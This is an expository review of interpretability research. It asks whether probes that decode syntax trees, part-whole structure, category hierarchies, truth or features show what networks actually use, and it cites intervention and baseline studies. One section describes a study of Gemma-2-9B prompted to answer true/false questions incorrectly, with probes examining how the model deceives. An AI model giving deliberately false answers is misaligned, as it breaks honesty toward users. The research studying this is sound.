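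The vectors at a phrase's last symbol and the positions immediately next to it are enough to identify the phrase's type. We would expect the information to be there, because a network that reads from left to right often can't determine the type any earlier. Small phrases became decodable earlier in training than large ones. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, found a similar order in networks that read in both directions. Those networks learned correlations over progressively longer distances, and so progressively higher levels of the tree.

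Allen-Zhu and Li also claim that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming. Their evidence is that attention from the end of one phrase favours the ends of the nearest earlier phrases, even after they subtract the average effect of distance. A dynamic programming parser would need to look up results in just those places. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) cites this work and another study as showing that transformers approximately implement the inside algorithm, a form of dynamic programming.

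The fixed-attention network gives reason to doubt this, because its phrases are just as decodable even though it can't direct its attention to the ends of phrases. Its predictions were also closer to the grammar's true probabilities than the standard GPT-2's (a divergence of 0.0011 compared with 0.0046), although the relative-attention network's were closer still (0.0004). So attention to phrase ends may help, but a network can learn these grammars well without it. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each network only once. They also didn't intervene on the vectors or the attention, so their experiments show what is decodable rather than what the networks use.

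### Which facts about brackets does a network use?

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran such interventions on two-layer networks trained on nested brackets of 20 or more types. Each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. Probes recovered the number of open brackets (the depth) and the tree distance between brackets. In the second layer, nearly all the attention at a closing bracket went to its matching opening bracket.

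Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4. Erasing the directions that encode depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task. This makes sense because the correct closing bracket depends on the type of the last open bracket, not on how many are open. However, intervening on the attention calculation showed that depth and distance help direct attention to the right bracket. The network seems to use both to reach the answer, even though erasing them from its vectors has little effect.

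They found much the same with template sentences in which up to three other nouns separate a subject from its verb. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four networks.

Depth mattered much more in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026). In the counter languages Singh studied, brackets of different types can overlap freely, so a closing bracket is allowed whenever a bracket of its type is open. Singh removed the main direction of a depth probe from the final vectors, just before the output layer. This cut the share of strings predicted without error to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Anything that determines the prediction has to be present in those vectors, so the experiment confirms that the output depends on depth, as the rules require, but shows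 little about how the network keeps count.

### Measuring tree shape without a supervised probe

A probe can decode a tree from a network that doesn't compute its vectors in a tree-like way. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, measured the computation more directly. If a network builds up meaning strictly along a tree, its vector for "red apples" depends only on those two words, whatever sentence they appear in. So they compared a phrase's vector in its full sentence with the vector the network produces when it can attend only to the words in that phrase.

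The distance between the two vectors shows how much the phrase depends on its surroundings. Adding up the distances for all the phrases in a tree $T$ gives a total $C(S,T)$ for the sentence $S$. The tree projection $\hat T$ is the tree with the lowest total, which a parsing algorithm can find approximately. The tree score compares it with random trees, averaged over a set of sentences $D$:

$$t=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{S\in D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_T\big[C(S,T)\big]-C(S,\hat T)\Big)$$

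The invented example "red apples rot" has two possible binary trees, which differ only in whether they contain the phrase "red apples" or "apples rot". If the distance is 0.1 for "red apples" and 0.5 for "apples rot", the projection groups "red" with "apples", and the tree score is the average distance minus the smaller one, 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If both distances are 0.1, the score is 0. Without the comparison with random trees, a network that ignores context altogether would look perfectly tree-like.

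Murty and colleagues also proved that the best tree-structured approximation to the network has an error no larger than the lowest total. So if the total is low, some network that computes along a tree produces similar vectors.

They applied the method to eight transformer encoders trained on three tasks, such as translating sentences into logical formulas. Seven became more tree-like during training, and on two of the tasks the projected trees moved steadily closer to the correct syntax. A supervised probe missed most of this change because its score levelled off early. On one task, it recovered worse trees than the projection did. The projection isn't fully independent of the correct trees, though, since the researchers used those trees to choose the layer from which to block attention.

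Encoders trained only to fill in hidden words didn't develop trees that matched the syntax. They were trained on little data, so the result may not apply to a model like BERT.

### Tree shape and late generalisation

On two of the tasks, the tree score was a better predictor than ordinary test accuracy of how accurate models were on new combinations of familiar parts. This comparison pooled checkpoints from the same training runs, and all of these measures tend to rise together during a run.

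A year later, *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used training data that fit two different rules. A network can turn "The dog will sleep" into a question by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front, and both rules give "Will the dog sleep?". The rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will sleep". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can bark sleep?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that bark will sleep?".

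They trained ten networks at each of five depths. Accuracy on sentences like those in training soon stopped improving, but accuracy on the new kind kept rising long afterwards. Where earlier studies had stopped training, accuracy on the new kind averaged less than 40% for questions and less than 50% for a similar task with verb forms. Much longer training raised both averages to around 80%. Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones mostly failed.

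The tree score was highest at the depth that generalised best. Two other possible predictors, the size of the weights and the concentration of attention, rose in all the networks and didn't distinguish successes from failures. The accuracy of the projected trees didn't either, because even the networks that failed had trees close to the correct syntax. The successful depth stood out in how closely the computation followed its tree. This is one possible reason that tree accuracy didn't predict grammatical ability across the 32 language models.

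The evidence is thin because Murty and colleagues compared tree scores at only three depths for each of two tasks. They also didn't test whether making a network more or less tree-like changed its generalisation.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) looks for the cause in the training data. It describes the data with two grammars, one in which the verb agrees with its subject and one in which it agrees with the most recent noun. It then tests whether transformers follow the grammar that an ideal Bayesian learner, which favours simple explanations, would choose when they generalise.

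### Changing what the instructions mean

Structural probes lack a good control task for whole trees, but an artificial world allows a more principled control. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied a 350-million-parameter model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gave the robot's starting state, its final state and the list of actions, but none of the states in between. They then used probes to try to recover properties of the missing states, such as the robot's position, from the model's vectors.

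A good score wouldn't show that the model tracks the robot, since the vectors might store only the list of actions, and the probe could be calculating the states from that list. To control for this, Jin and Rinard trained a second probe on the same vectors, using labels generated with the actions' meanings swapped, so that "turn right", for example, might turn the robot left. These labels are just as hard to calculate from the list, so if the first probe does better, the model must have learned something about the actions' original meanings.

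| States probed | Probe | Real meanings (%) | Lead over swapped meanings (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6–10 actions | One hidden layer | 48 | 12 |
| | Two hidden layers | 51 | 15 |
| After 1–5 or 11–15 actions | One hidden layer | 52 | 4 |
| | Two hidden layers | 58 | 7 |

The model had seen final states only for programs of 6 to 10 actions. It appears to represent the other states better when judged by raw score, but worse when judged by lead. The smaller probe scored 52 points on the other states, but it could also score 48 with meanings the model had never encountered. The larger probe had the larger lead in both cases, so a more complex probe isn't always less trustworthy.

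Jin and Rinard accept that the method is hard to apply to natural language. It needs an alternative set of rules that would have produced different training text, and it is unclear what English would look like if, for example, "dog" were an adverb.

### What carries over to English

Controlled sets of English sentences are a compromise between artificial grammars and ordinary text. For *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information in Large Language Models*, Chen, Miller and colleagues (2026) generated about 23,000 sentence pairs covering ten grammatical transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the distance between the vectors for the original and transformed sentences grew during training, with a sharp rise around step 64,000. Chen and colleagues interpret this growth as the emergence of structural information,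 but the distance would also grow if all the model's vectors became longer.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to carry out the transformations. A linear probe separated the ten types almost perfectly, but the prompts named each transformation with a letter, which may be all that the probe detected. The model got 96.4% of single transformations exactly right. It got no combinations of two transformations exactly right, including those it had trained on, so these scores don't show that the model encodes structure it can use only in familiar ways. In tests that included the intermediate sentence, which allow a fairer comparison, it scored 82.7% on familiar combinations and 4.9% on new ones, although there were only two new combinations.

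There is some direct evidence that mechanisms learned from artificial languages carry over to natural language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on formal languages before natural language. Attention heads that developed in the first stage remained crucial to the models' performance on tests of English syntax. The first stage also let a 1-billion-parameter model reach the same loss with 33% fewer training tokens. So a network can reuse mechanisms for hierarchy in an artificial language when it learns English, but this doesn't show that a network trained only on English would develop the same mechanisms.

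Proofs have a similar limit. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) shows that deep transformers can predict the next word in context-free languages of fixed depth, but it does not show that training leads them to do so in the way the proof describes.

English may not require the methods needed for the hardest artificial grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a GPT-2 with about 100,000 parameters could learn a grammar derived from the Penn Treebank, whose strings average 28 symbols and are much less locally ambiguous. A model of English could therefore rely on simpler methods, along with cues from word meaning that artificial strings lack.

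Warnings about probing methods carry over to English better than findings about the networks do. Jin and Rinard's raw scores gave the wrong ranking even though every label was exact and the model had learned from a million examples of a simple world. Researchers have less reason to trust raw scores on English, where the labels depend on an annotation scheme and nobody can list all the shortcuts.

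## Do claims about part-whole and category hierarchies survive the same checks?

The parts of an object in a picture can also form a tree, in which a person has a face, the face has a nose, and the nose has nostrils. Categories form trees too, in which dogs are mammals and mammals are animals. Researchers have looked for both kinds of tree in neural networks, and the evidence has the same weak points as the evidence for syntax.

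### A different tree for every picture

*How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network* (Hinton, 2021) explains why part-whole trees are difficult for a neural network to represent. A computer program can set aside memory for each part it finds in an image and store a pointer from the part to its whole. A neural network can't, because it has the same neurons and connections for every image, and a neuron can't quickly take on a new role.

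Capsule networks get around this by reserving a group of neurons, called a capsule, in advance for each type of part or object. Each capsule outputs a vector whose length should show how likely it is that the part is present, and whose direction should encode properties such as position and orientation. For each image, the network connects the active capsules into a tree. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton built the best-known version, CapsNet, in 2017.

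CapsNet chooses the connections by a procedure called routing by agreement. Renzulli, Tartaglione and Grangetto (2022), in *REM*, give the steps as follows, where $u_i$ is the vector of part $i$ and $v_j$ the vector of whole $j$:

$$\hat u_{j|i}=W_{ij}u_i \qquad c_{ij}=\frac{e^{b_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{b_{ik}}} \qquad s_j=\sum_i c_{ij}\,\hat u_{j|i}$$

$$v_j=\frac{\lVert s_j\rVert^2}{1+\lVert s_j\rVert^2}\,\frac{s_j}{\lVert s_j\rVert} \qquad b_{ij}\leftarrow b_{ij}+v_j\cdot\hat u_{j|i}$$

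A trained matrix $W_{ij}$ maps each part's vector to a prediction of each whole's vector, called the part's vote. The coupling coefficients $c_{ij}$ divide each part's influence among the wholes. Each whole's vector is the weighted sum of its votes, shortened to a length below 1. If a part's vote agrees with that vector, the coefficient between the part and the whole increases, and the procedure then repeats.

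In this invented example, the image contains a nose and a mouth, and the network has capsules for two possible wholes.

| Part | Vote for "face" | Vote for "house" |
|---|---|---|
| Nose | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Mouth | (2, 0) | (0, −2) |

All the $b_{ij}$ start at 0, so each part starts with a coefficient of 0.5 for each whole. The weighted sum for the face is (2, 0), which becomes (0.8, 0) after shortening, while the two votes for the house cancel out. Each vote for the face has a dot product of 1.6 with the face's vector, so each part's coefficient for the face rises to 0.83 and its coefficient for the house falls to 0.17. A second round brings them to 0.97 and 0.03. If we read the large coefficients as edges, we get a tree in which the nose and the mouth belong to a face.

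### Does routing build a tree?

Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, tested two assumptions behind this reading. The first is that an active capsule stands for something in the image regardless of viewpoint. The second is that the coupling coefficients encode which parts belong to which wholes.

If the second assumption holds, the coefficients should change from image to image. Mitterreiter and colleagues measured each coefficient's standard deviation across images and compared it with that of a perfect router. A perfect router sends each part to exactly one of $n$ capsules and uses each capsule equally often, so its coefficients have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\tfrac1n(1-\tfrac1n)}$. Multiplying the average ratio of the measured standard deviation to the perfect router's by $n$ gives a rough count of the capsules a part is routed among.

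They trained ten networks with five layers of capsules on handwritten digits and measured routing on AffNIST, a version of the digits with random rotations, shifts and distortions.

| Routing step | Live capsules in the layer above | Ratio to perfect routing | Capsules chosen between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 0.38 | 3.8 |

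Mitterreiter and colleagues call the routing almost static because the counts for steps 2 and 3 are below two, and they conclude that it doesn't encode a tree for each image. The ratios complicate this conclusion a little, since step 3 has the same ratio as step 1 and a lower count only because fewer capsules are available. Much of the problem is therefore that most capsules in the middle layers are dead, meaning their vectors stay close to zero for every image.

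In the fourth layer, 63% of the 16 capsules were dead. That left fewer than six alive on average, too few to give each of the ten digits its own. Training can't easily revive dead capsules, because the updates to a capsule's outgoing weights get smaller as its activity falls, and the updates to its activity get smaller as those weights shrink. In the first layer, by contrast, every capsule was active for every image, so none of them could stand for a part that some digits have and others lack.

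The first assumption, that a capsule's length shows only whether something is present, also failed. Under that assumption, rotating or shifting the image shouldn't change the length, but the correlation between lengths before and after fell steadily as the rotation or shift grew, even in the first layer. *SynDaCaTE* (2025), a synthetic dataset for studying part-whole inference, separates finding the parts in an image from inferring the wholes from those parts. In these terms, CapsNet already had trouble with the first step, and better routing alone wouldn't fix that.

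Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained networks with uniform routing, where every coupling coefficient has the same fixed value and no tree can form. On AffNIST, uniform routing was more accurate in all 21 architectures they list, with 92% against 88% in the best case. This is strong evidence against the tree, because AffNIST contains the kind of changes that capsules were supposed to handle well.

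They say that uniform routing also did better on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, but their figures show the opposite. Routing by agreement was more accurate in 19 of 21 architectures and tied in the other two. So routing by agreement can help a network classify images, but a gain in accuracy doesn't show that it helps by building a tree.

Renzulli and colleagues found the opposite problem in the original CapsNet, which has one routing step from 1,152 part capsules to ten digit capsules. They rounded its coefficients to a few levels and still found 8,147 different patterns of connections across 10,000 test images. These results are compatible, since small changes in some of the 1,152 coefficients can create a new pattern for nearly every image even if each coefficient varies little. After pruning weights to make the connections more regular, they could use static trees without losing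 performance, so most of the variation in connections between images was apparently unnecessary for recognising digits.

Both studies concern CapsNet's routing by agreement. Mitterreiter and colleagues expect similar problems wherever routing uses the same kind of coefficients, but they didn't test the many later variants.

### Islands of identical vectors

By 2021 Hinton had concluded that capsules had a basic weakness, which is that their designer has to decide which parts are the same type. If a car headlight and an eye share a capsule, the network can't use it to determine whether the whole is a car or a face, but if they have separate capsules, the network can't use what the two parts have in common.

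His alternative, GLOM, gives every location in the image its own stack of vectors, one for each level of the tree, and has no routing. Locations that belong to the same part have the same vector at that part's level. In the table, identical letters stand for identical vectors.

| Level | Nostril | Tip of the nose | Upper lip | Collar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A | A | A | A |
| Face or shirt | B | B | B | C |
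| Nose, mouth or collar | D | D | E | F |

Each island of equal vectors is a node of the tree. To form the islands, GLOM repeatedly replaces each vector with a weighted average of its previous value, predictions from the levels below and above, and similar vectors at nearby locations. Hinton writes that the paper "does not describe a working system".

The design suggests looking for islands in a trained network, but they would be evidence of a part-whole tree only if their borders followed the borders of parts better than colour and nearness alone would predict. Averaging over nearby locations makes their vectors more alike whatever the image shows, and nearby patches of an image often look alike anyway.

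In vision transformers, which split an image into patches and compute a vector for each, attention lets every patch draw on all the others, so the vector for a patch of a bird's wing may encode the whole bird. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) calls this intra-object leakage. A probe that recovers "bird" from the wing's vector could be detecting this leakage even if the network doesn't represent the wing as part of the bird. The paper's remedy is a model that first finds the parts, then processes each one with attention to the rest of the image blocked. Blocking attention in the same way would be a useful control for probes.

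### Is "mammal" the same as "animal" plus something perpendicular?

The best-known geometric claim about categories comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They studied a language model's last step, which takes the dot product of the model's final vector with a fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary, called the token's unembedding vector. The larger the dot product, the more likely the token.

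Suppose some vector stands for the concept "animal". Adding it to the model's final vector should make animal words more likely, but it shouldn't favour "dog" over "sparrow". That requires it to have the same dot product with every animal word. Park and colleagues prove that, if such vectors exist, the difference between a child concept and its parent is perpendicular to the parent:

$$\ell_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\ell_{\text{mammal}}-\ell_{\text{animal}})=0$$

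For example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" keep the whole animal component and add a step perpendicular to it. The next level down adds another perpendicular step. Each edge does much the same in the ideal geometry of the structural probe, but here the steps to two siblings needn't be perpendicular to each other.

Park and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They whitened the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them so that their dimensions average zero, vary equally and are uncorrelated. They then estimated each concept's vector from some of its words by looking for a direction along which those words have large and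 similar values.

Words held out from the estimate had about the predicted value along their concept's vector, while random words had values close to zero. When Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words no longer matched the prediction. This is good evidence that the vectors encode the categories, but it is less clear whether the right angles are also evidence of a hierarchy.

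### Right angles from nonsense categories

A pattern that a hierarchy would produce is evidence of a hierarchy only if simpler causes wouldn't also produce it. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the right angles fail this test. They ran Park and colleagues' code on emotion words, on five nonsense categories of randomly chosen objects, and on a random unembedding matrix, and found the same geometry each time.

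They blame whitening and the large number of dimensions. Whitening spreads the word vectors out, and random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, with the cosine of the angle between two of them typically about 0.02. To see why this is enough, suppose four words have perpendicular vectors of length 1 and a concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

| Concept | Dog | Cat | Sparrow | Crow |
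|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ | ¼ |
| Mammal | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Mammal minus animal | ¼ | ¼ | −¼ | −¼ |

The dot product of the first and last rows is zero, as the theory predicts. But it is also zero if we replace "mammal" with a meaningless category that contains only "dog" and "crow". Any smaller set inside a larger one gives the same result, so the right angle reflects only that one list of words contains the other. (Golechha and colleagues' own worked example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, and this particular relation then fails.)

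Their experiment with emotions is a less convincing objection than the nonsense categories, which contain no hierarchy to find. They expected joyful words to have negative values along the direction for "sadness", but found values around zero. Park and colleagues' theory predicts zero for every word outside a category, including opposites, so this result is consistent with it.

The objection also doesn't explain the result on held-out words. Park and colleagues' category vectors predicted where new words would fall, which the average of "dog" and "crow" can't do for a third word. So the models' vectors do group words by category, even if the right angles add little.

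### Co-occurrence as a simpler cause

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, propose another cause, which is present in the text itself. Using English Wikipedia, they measured how much more often two words appear near each other than their frequencies would predict. On average, this excess falls roughly exponentially with the words' distance $d$ in the WordNet tree:

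$$f(d)=1.967\,e^{-1.235\,d}$$

The excess is 0.57 for a category and its parent, 0.17 for siblings and 0.01 for cousins. Methods such as word2vec build word vectors whose dot products approximate these values. Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular tree, if the excess is positive and falls with distance, the main directions of variation in such vectors separate large branches before small ones.

In a four-word example, "flower" and "tree" are siblings under "plant", "bird" and "fish" are siblings under "animal", and each plant word is a cousin of each animal word. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, has strength (eigenvalue) 1.967 + 0.166 − 2 × 0.014 = 2.105. The patterns separating "flower" from "tree" and "bird" from "fish" each have strength 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.801. The broad split is therefore stronger, even though the calculation uses only how often pairs of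 words occur together.

Nava and Wyart tested the prediction on thousands of 15-word trees sampled from WordNet. They compared the predicted directions with those in two sets of vectors, one built from the Wikipedia counts and one taken from Gemma-2B's unembeddings. Both sets matched the prediction clearly better than two shuffled baselines did. The first baseline shuffled the vectors across the whole vocabulary, and the second shuffled them only within each tree, which keeps the same 15 vectors but puts them in the wrong places. The match was much weaker in the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, but still better than the baselines.

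They then repeated Park and colleagues' test for right angles. In both Gemma and their co-occurrence model, the cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero. When they replaced each true parent with a random concept, the cosine was well away from zero.

That last baseline is easier to beat than it looks. If a concept and its false parent have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine is −0.71 by geometry alone. Replacing the parent also removes the overlap between the two word lists, and that overlap alone produces a right angle in the four-word example. A better baseline keeps the lists and shuffles the vectors among the words. Nava and Wyart report that shuffling also moves the cosine away from zero, which seems to contradict Golechha and colleagues' results with random vectors.

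A possible explanation is that Nava and Wyart estimated each concept from a separate random 70% of its words, so some of a child's words were missing from its parent's sample. If the word vectors were perpendicular and the child had half as many words as its parent, the cosine would be about −0.24 instead of 0, by my calculation.

 Real categories would then come closer to a right angle than nonsense ones do, and the pattern would carry some information after all.

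The co-occurrence result is also limited, because Nava and Wyart tested for right angles using idealised vectors rather than vectors built from the raw Wikipedia counts. They calculated the idealised vectors from the fitted formula, which takes distances in WordNet as its input, so the tree was there from the start. The experiment shows that right angles can arise without any mechanism devoted to hierarchies, but not that raw co-occurrence produces them. The raw counts did produce the splits from broad to narrow.

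Nava and Wyart still call the geometry of the category tree in the models real and robust. They object to Park and colleagues' explanation that the vectors are perpendicular so that a model can change one concept without disturbing others. If the statistics of text already lead to nearly the same arrangement, finding it in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it for that purpose.

### Averages and right angles in other layers

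Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 44 vision and language models in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, representing each concept by the average vector of its members. They report that, at every layer, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was at right angles to the parent's vector, with a cosine of about 0. Parent and child vectors had an average cosine of about 0.72, and two siblings' differences from their parent had a cosine of about −0.30.

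Averaging could explain some of this. If a parent's members are exactly those of its children, and the children are equally large, the parent's vector is the average of theirs. The differences between the children's vectors and the parent's must then add to zero, so the dot products of these differences with the parent also average zero, whatever the vectors are. The differences must also point away from each other on average. For four children with differences of equal length, the average cosine between siblings is −1/3, close to the reported value. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the pattern depends on meaning.

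### Changing a city's country

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, went beyond geometry and changed the models' vectors. Their method, linear hierarchical encoding, approximates how a model gets from a child such as "Osaka" to its parent "Japan" with a linear map:

$$R(s)=Ws+b$$

Here $s$ is the child's vector in an earlier layer and $R(s)$ approximates the parent's vector in a later one. Each level of the tree has its own map in each domain, such as locations or organisms. Running a map backwards from Japan's vector gives a direction for "part of Japan". This works for parents absent from training, so Sakata and colleagues could train on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and test on places in Asia and Africa.

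They measured accuracy as how often the direction with the largest dot product belongs to the right parent. They measured intervention success as how often the model comes to prefer a new parent after they subtract the old parent's direction from the child's vector and add the new parent's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the table compares their method with a baseline that averages the vectors of a parent's children.

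| Domain | Accuracy, averaging | Accuracy, linear map | Success, averaging | Success, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.57 |

The interventions are good evidence that Llama uses information along these directions. Accuracy alone would have been weak evidence. When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain and applied it to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but intervention success dropped sharply and was almost zero for some pairs of domains. In Qwen3 14B, accuracy on organisms was 0.80 but intervention success was 0.12.

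Sakata and colleagues also claim that the hierarchies have a similar shape in all five domains. On a measure of how much clouds of points differ in shape, the domains were 1.88 apart on average and 4.87 from sets of nouns with no hierarchy. But the hierarchy points were directions calculated with the linear maps and scaled to length 1, while the noun points came straight from the model. This difference in processing could account for much of the gap.

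It is also unclear how far the directions form a tree. A model could store a city's country, region and continent as three unlinked facts, each decodable and used. In a tree, the lower level would determine the higher ones, but some of the errors suggest that the levels are unlinked. The directions place the Chinese city of Leping in India but also in Eastern Asia, and they class the dolphin as both a cetacean and a fish. Sakata and colleagues measure an intervention's success only at the level they edit. A stricter test would change Cairo's country from Egypt to Japan and check whether the model then also places Cairo in Asia.

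## Do the same gaps appear when probes look for truth or number?

Probes can also decode whether a statement is true and how many objects an image contains. Neither property involves a hierarchy, so these cases can show whether the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses occurs only with trees.

### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Each prompt contained a factual statement and told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe is a single direction $w$ in the vector at the end of the prompt, at layer 20. It gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one 98% of the time. (This percentage is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.)

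To find out what the probe relies on, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and this dictionary had 16,384 of them. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$, then

$$h\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i \qquad\text{and so}\qquad w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

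The second sum splits the probe's output into one contribution per feature. Tiwari and colleagues chose sets of 16 features in different ways, subtracted each set's part from the vector, and let the model answer.

| Features removed | How they were chosen | Answers changed (%) | Change in the probe's output (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probe weight | $w\cdot d_i$ furthest from zero | 6.1 | 16.4 |
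| Highest gradient | small changes in activity affect the answer most | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Shared | high in both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Highest contribution | probe weight and activity together | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| Random | at random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The features with the highest probe weights change the probe's output over three times as much as the shared features do, but they change only half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone don't show which features the model uses.

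That conclusion seems right, but the paper's title suggests a wider gap than the experiment found. Removing the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model uses the direction. Removing the features that contribute most to the probe's output changed nearly as many, although the researchers chose them without looking at the model's answers. The failure is specific to ranking features by weight. This ranking puts a feature with weight 2 and activity 0.1 above one with weight 0.5 and activity 4, even though the first contributes 0.2 to the probe's output and the second contributes 2. Low activity can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the features with the highest weights shortened the vector by 13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared features.

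The changed answers are also hard to interpret. A model that followed the instruction would never be right, but Gemma was right 40% of the time, because it answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements. Removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way. That is 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, so the effect is less one-sided in percentages than in counts.

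If half of the statements were true, the reported accuracies imply that about 70 of the 82 "True" answers lost overall were for true statements. We would expect this if the features carry information about truth, but a general push towards the word "False" could have the same effect if the model was less sure of its answers to true statements. Tiwari and colleagues accept that they haven't shown how the model deceives.

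They also tried a logistic regression probe, which had a training accuracy of at least 98% however strongly they penalised large weights. Only about 4 of its 30 most heavily weighted features were the same with the strongest penalty as with no penalty. Two probes can therefore be almost equally accurate but suggest quite different explanations.

### Does the dictionary matter?

An explanation in terms of features also depends on the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing a feature carries over to its match in a second autoencoder. The effect carried over for 54, 230 and 356 of 512 matched pairs in three settings,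 and for none of the randomly matched pairs. Tiwari and colleagues used a single autoencoder, so another one might have given them a different set of 16 features. Their result for the whole direction doesn't depend on the choice of autoencoder.

Even a successful edit is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders whose features had to stay close to their random starting directions. One test was to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in without changing its answer about the language spoken there. The restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

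"Close" here means only a cosine of at least 0.8. A direction that meets this limit can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a more useful direction, whereas two random directions would be nearly perpendicular. The restricted features could therefore still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. That is still high for random directions, probably because the test trains a mask to pick which of 73,728 features to change, and with so many features, some combination is likely to work.

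### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Autoencoders can be compared with an untrained baseline, just as probes can. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A separate language model wrote a description of each feature from passages where the feature was active. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the feature.

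In many settings, especially in the larger models, these descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only in another control, which kept the trained weights but replaced each word's input vector with fresh random noise.

The reason is much the same as for probes on untrained networks. Random weights preserve a lot of information about the words. One feature in an untrained Pythia model was active on "papers", whether the text was about abrasive papers, essays or vehicle documents. Such a feature is easy to describe, and the network needs no training to produce it. The description method is also less constrained than a treebank probe, because annotators fix the trees in advance, while the language model writes its description after it is given data on what the feature does.

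Heap and colleagues found that entropy, which measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different words, does separate the trained networks from the random ones. A feature active on only one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four words has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models and stayed low in the random ones. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. But in the largest model, only the trained version had features that were active on many words and still matched their descriptions.

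They stress that their result doesn't show that autoencoders find nothing in trained networks, and work on proteins supports this caution. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained autoencoders on a small model of protein sequences and compared the features with a database of known biological structures, such as binding sites. Up to 2,548 features per layer matched a known structure. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, none did, although hundreds of features still tracked single amino acids, the protein equivalent of single words. An untrained baseline is therefore most useful when the score requires information beyond a single word or amino acid.

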